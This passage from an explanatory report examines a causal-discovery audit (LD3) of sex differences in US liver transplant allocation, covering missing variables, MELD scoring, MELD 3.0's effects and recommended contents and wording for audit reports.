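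LD3's two estimates for 2017–2019 differ by 0.8 points, although the lists differ only in whether they include blood type. Blood type does not depend on sex, so adding it should hardly change the estimate. The difference is probably noise from the estimation procedure, and it is small compared with the width of the 95% intervals (1.6 to 4.9 points and 0.8 to 4.2 points).

The paper doesn't state which sex it coded as 1, so the positive sign doesn't show whether men or women had the advantage. Men most likely did. According to *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* (2024), women's transplant rate was 9% lower than men's before MELD was introduced and 14% lower afterwards. An auditor with the data could confirm the direction by comparing men's and women's raw transplant rates.

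LD3 needed at most 75 tests and about 0.1 seconds per run, while PC needed between 35,943 and 72,517 tests and took four to nine minutes. The difference matters most for checking whether the results are stable, because repeating the search on 1,000 resamples of the data would take LD3 less than two minutes and PC at least 64 hours.

PC also returned arrows such as weight → sex, and LDECC returned arrows from the transplant to variables recorded before it. These errors make LD3's lists look better by comparison but do not show that the lists are complete.

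### Signs that the liver data are incomplete

Education and ethnicity appear on LD3's lists in every run, although neither is among the criteria of urgency, compatibility and location. Maasch and colleagues suggest that they may indicate discrimination and deserve further investigation. The two variables could also stand in for causes missing from the data, such as which hospital listed the patient or how far the patient could travel for an organ.

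LD3 missed blood type in three of four runs, even though blood type determines which livers a patient can receive. This probably did little harm, because blood type is unrelated to sex.

Omitting height would be more serious. The women in the data average 162 cm and the men 176 cm, and a donor's liver can be too large for a small patient. LD3 never returned height, but height was hard to detect because the candidates also included body mass index, which is calculated from height and weight. Once weight and body mass index are fixed, height adds almost no information. The auditor should remove body mass index, run LD3 again and keep height in the adjustment set whatever the result.

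The records also describe patients mostly as they were when they joined the list. Hospitals update MELD scores while patients wait, and the current score determines priority. A patient whose score rose from 20 to 35 therefore looks the same in this analysis as one whose score stayed at 20. The definition of region also needs checking because it covers where a patient was "listed or transplanted". If the registry updated the region after a transplant, the outcome would have affected one of its supposed causes.

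### How sex could affect who gets a liver

The MELD formula did not include sex until July 2023, and these data end in October 2022. The direct effect therefore can't come from the formula giving men and women different points for the same test results.

The best-known explanation is the way MELD measures kidney function. It uses creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women have less muscle on average, so they have less creatinine and receive fewer points for the same loss of kidney function. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* (2024) calls creatinine the main factor behind the sex gap. This effect follows the path sex → MELD score → transplant. LD3 held the initial MELD score fixed, so its estimate leaves out most of it.

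Other routes may still be part of the estimate:

| Possible route from sex to transplant | What the data record | Included in LD3's direct effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Women receive lower MELD scores because of creatinine | MELD score at listing | Mostly not |
| Women receive fewer exception points, partly because liver cancer is more common in men | Exception status and diagnosis | Mostly not |
| Women are sicker than men with the same score, and more of them die or become too ill before an offer | Nothing beyond the score and diagnosis | Yes |
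| Scores change differently for men and women while they wait | Only the score at listing | Yes |
| Donor livers are too large for smaller patients | Height and weight, but LD3 kept only weight | Partly |
| Hospitals turn down more offers on behalf of women | Nothing | Yes |
| Someone prefers to give livers to men | Nothing | Yes |

Body size and changes after listing are the first things to check, because size clearly differs by sex and current scores directly affect priority. The data cannot rule out a preference for men, but they contain no evidence that specifically supports one.

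The outcome also combines several stages. To receive a liver, a patient has to survive until an offer arrives, rank high enough to get it, and have a hospital that accepts it. Even a correctly estimated direct effect would not show which stage was responsible. With records of individual offers, the auditor could test separately whether women received fewer offers and whether hospitals declined offers for women more often.

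### The sex gap since MELD 3.0

MELD 3.0 replaced the previous formula in July 2023. Duong, Huynh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reply* that it gives women 1.33 extra points to reduce the long-standing sex difference in waiting-list deaths. It also adds albumin, a blood protein, and limits the influence of high creatinine.

Sex is now a parent of the MELD score, so a correct audit of the score would give an SDC of 1. This direct effect favours women and is meant to offset the disadvantage creatinine creates for them. An SDC of 1 therefore doesn't show that a rule is unfair or which group it favours.

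In a newer audit of transplants, the bonus is part of the indirect effect if the auditor holds the MELD 3.0 score fixed, but part of the direct effect if the auditor holds the blood tests fixed instead. The auditor also has to choose the protected attribute more carefully because, according to Duong and colleagues, the registry replaced its "Gender" field with "Birth sex" and added a separate field for the sex used in the MELD calculation.

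The evidence on whether the new formula has helped is limited. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, compared patients who joined the list before and after the change. They measured the share who survived for 180 days on the list:

| Joined the list | Women | Men | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to July 2023 | 92.94% | 93.89% | 0.95 |
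| July 2023 to September 2024 | 92.26% | 92.77% | 0.51 |

Di Napoli and colleagues conclude that MELD 3.0 failed to close the gap. Across the two periods, women's risk of death was about 16% higher than men's. But the gap in the table narrowed by 0.44 points, and the paper's standard errors imply a margin of error of about 1.5 points on that change. The gap could therefore have closed completely, stayed the same or grown.

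The comparison also makes any improvement harder to see. It counts patients who joined the list in the first half of 2023 under the old system, but most of them spent part of their 180 days under the new one. The expected benefit was also small, since the simulation that supported the change predicted 7,788 deaths instead of 7,850, a reduction of less than 1%.

MELD 3.0 may also leave some routes unaddressed. It gives every woman the same bonus regardless of height, and Di Napoli and colleagues cite evidence that women shorter than 166 cm are more likely to die while waiting. For patients with liver cancer, *Sex-based Disparities in Liver Transplantation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2024) describes the effect of the new score as unclear. None of this evidence shows whether LD3's estimate of about 3 points has changed, because survival on the waiting list is a different outcome from receiving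 a transplant. Finding out would require repeating the audit with data from after July 2023.

### What an audit report should state

Readers can judge an LD3 result only if they know what went into it. A report should include:

- **Variables:** the protected attribute, the outcome, the dates and all the candidate variables, with their categories. It should also state which group a positive effect favours.
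- **Missing inputs:** every known or likely direct cause that the data leave out or record only roughly, and how the auditor knows about it.
- **Settings:** every method, independence test and significance level the auditor tried, with the variables each run returned.
- **Both outputs:** the SDC with the p-value of its test, and the estimated direct effect with its interval, even if they disagree.
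- **Sensitivity:** how strong a missing cause would have to be to explain the result.
- **Conclusion:** wording that goes no further than the evidence.

A simple calculation is often enough for the sensitivity entry. If a missing factor affects everyone equally, its contribution to the apparent direct effect is the size of the factor's effect multiplied by the difference in how common it is between otherwise similar members of the two groups. Suppose a poor size match lowers a patient's chance of a transplant by 20 percentage points. If poor matches were 16 percentage points more common among women than among men with the same recorded characteristics, they would explain the whole estimate of 3.2 points. If they were 9 points more common, they would explain 1.8 points, and the interval for the remaining effect would just reach zero. Neither figure is implausible, given how much height differs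 by sex.

In an ethical statement, Maasch and colleagues urge researchers to be careful about how they communicate such findings, whether or not they find evidence of discrimination. Their own phrase for the liver result, "causal evidence of direct discrimination", is too strong for these data. For COMPAS, the evidence supports a statement like this:

Black defendants scored about 0.7 deciles higher than white defendants with similar recorded ages, charges and criminal histories. The data omit most of the questionnaire answers used to compute the score, so this difference does not show that the score uses race.

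For the liver data, a suitable statement would be:

Women were probably about 3 percentage points less likely to receive a transplant than men with similar records at listing. The data do not show whether this was due to body size, changes in health, declined offers or a preference for men.
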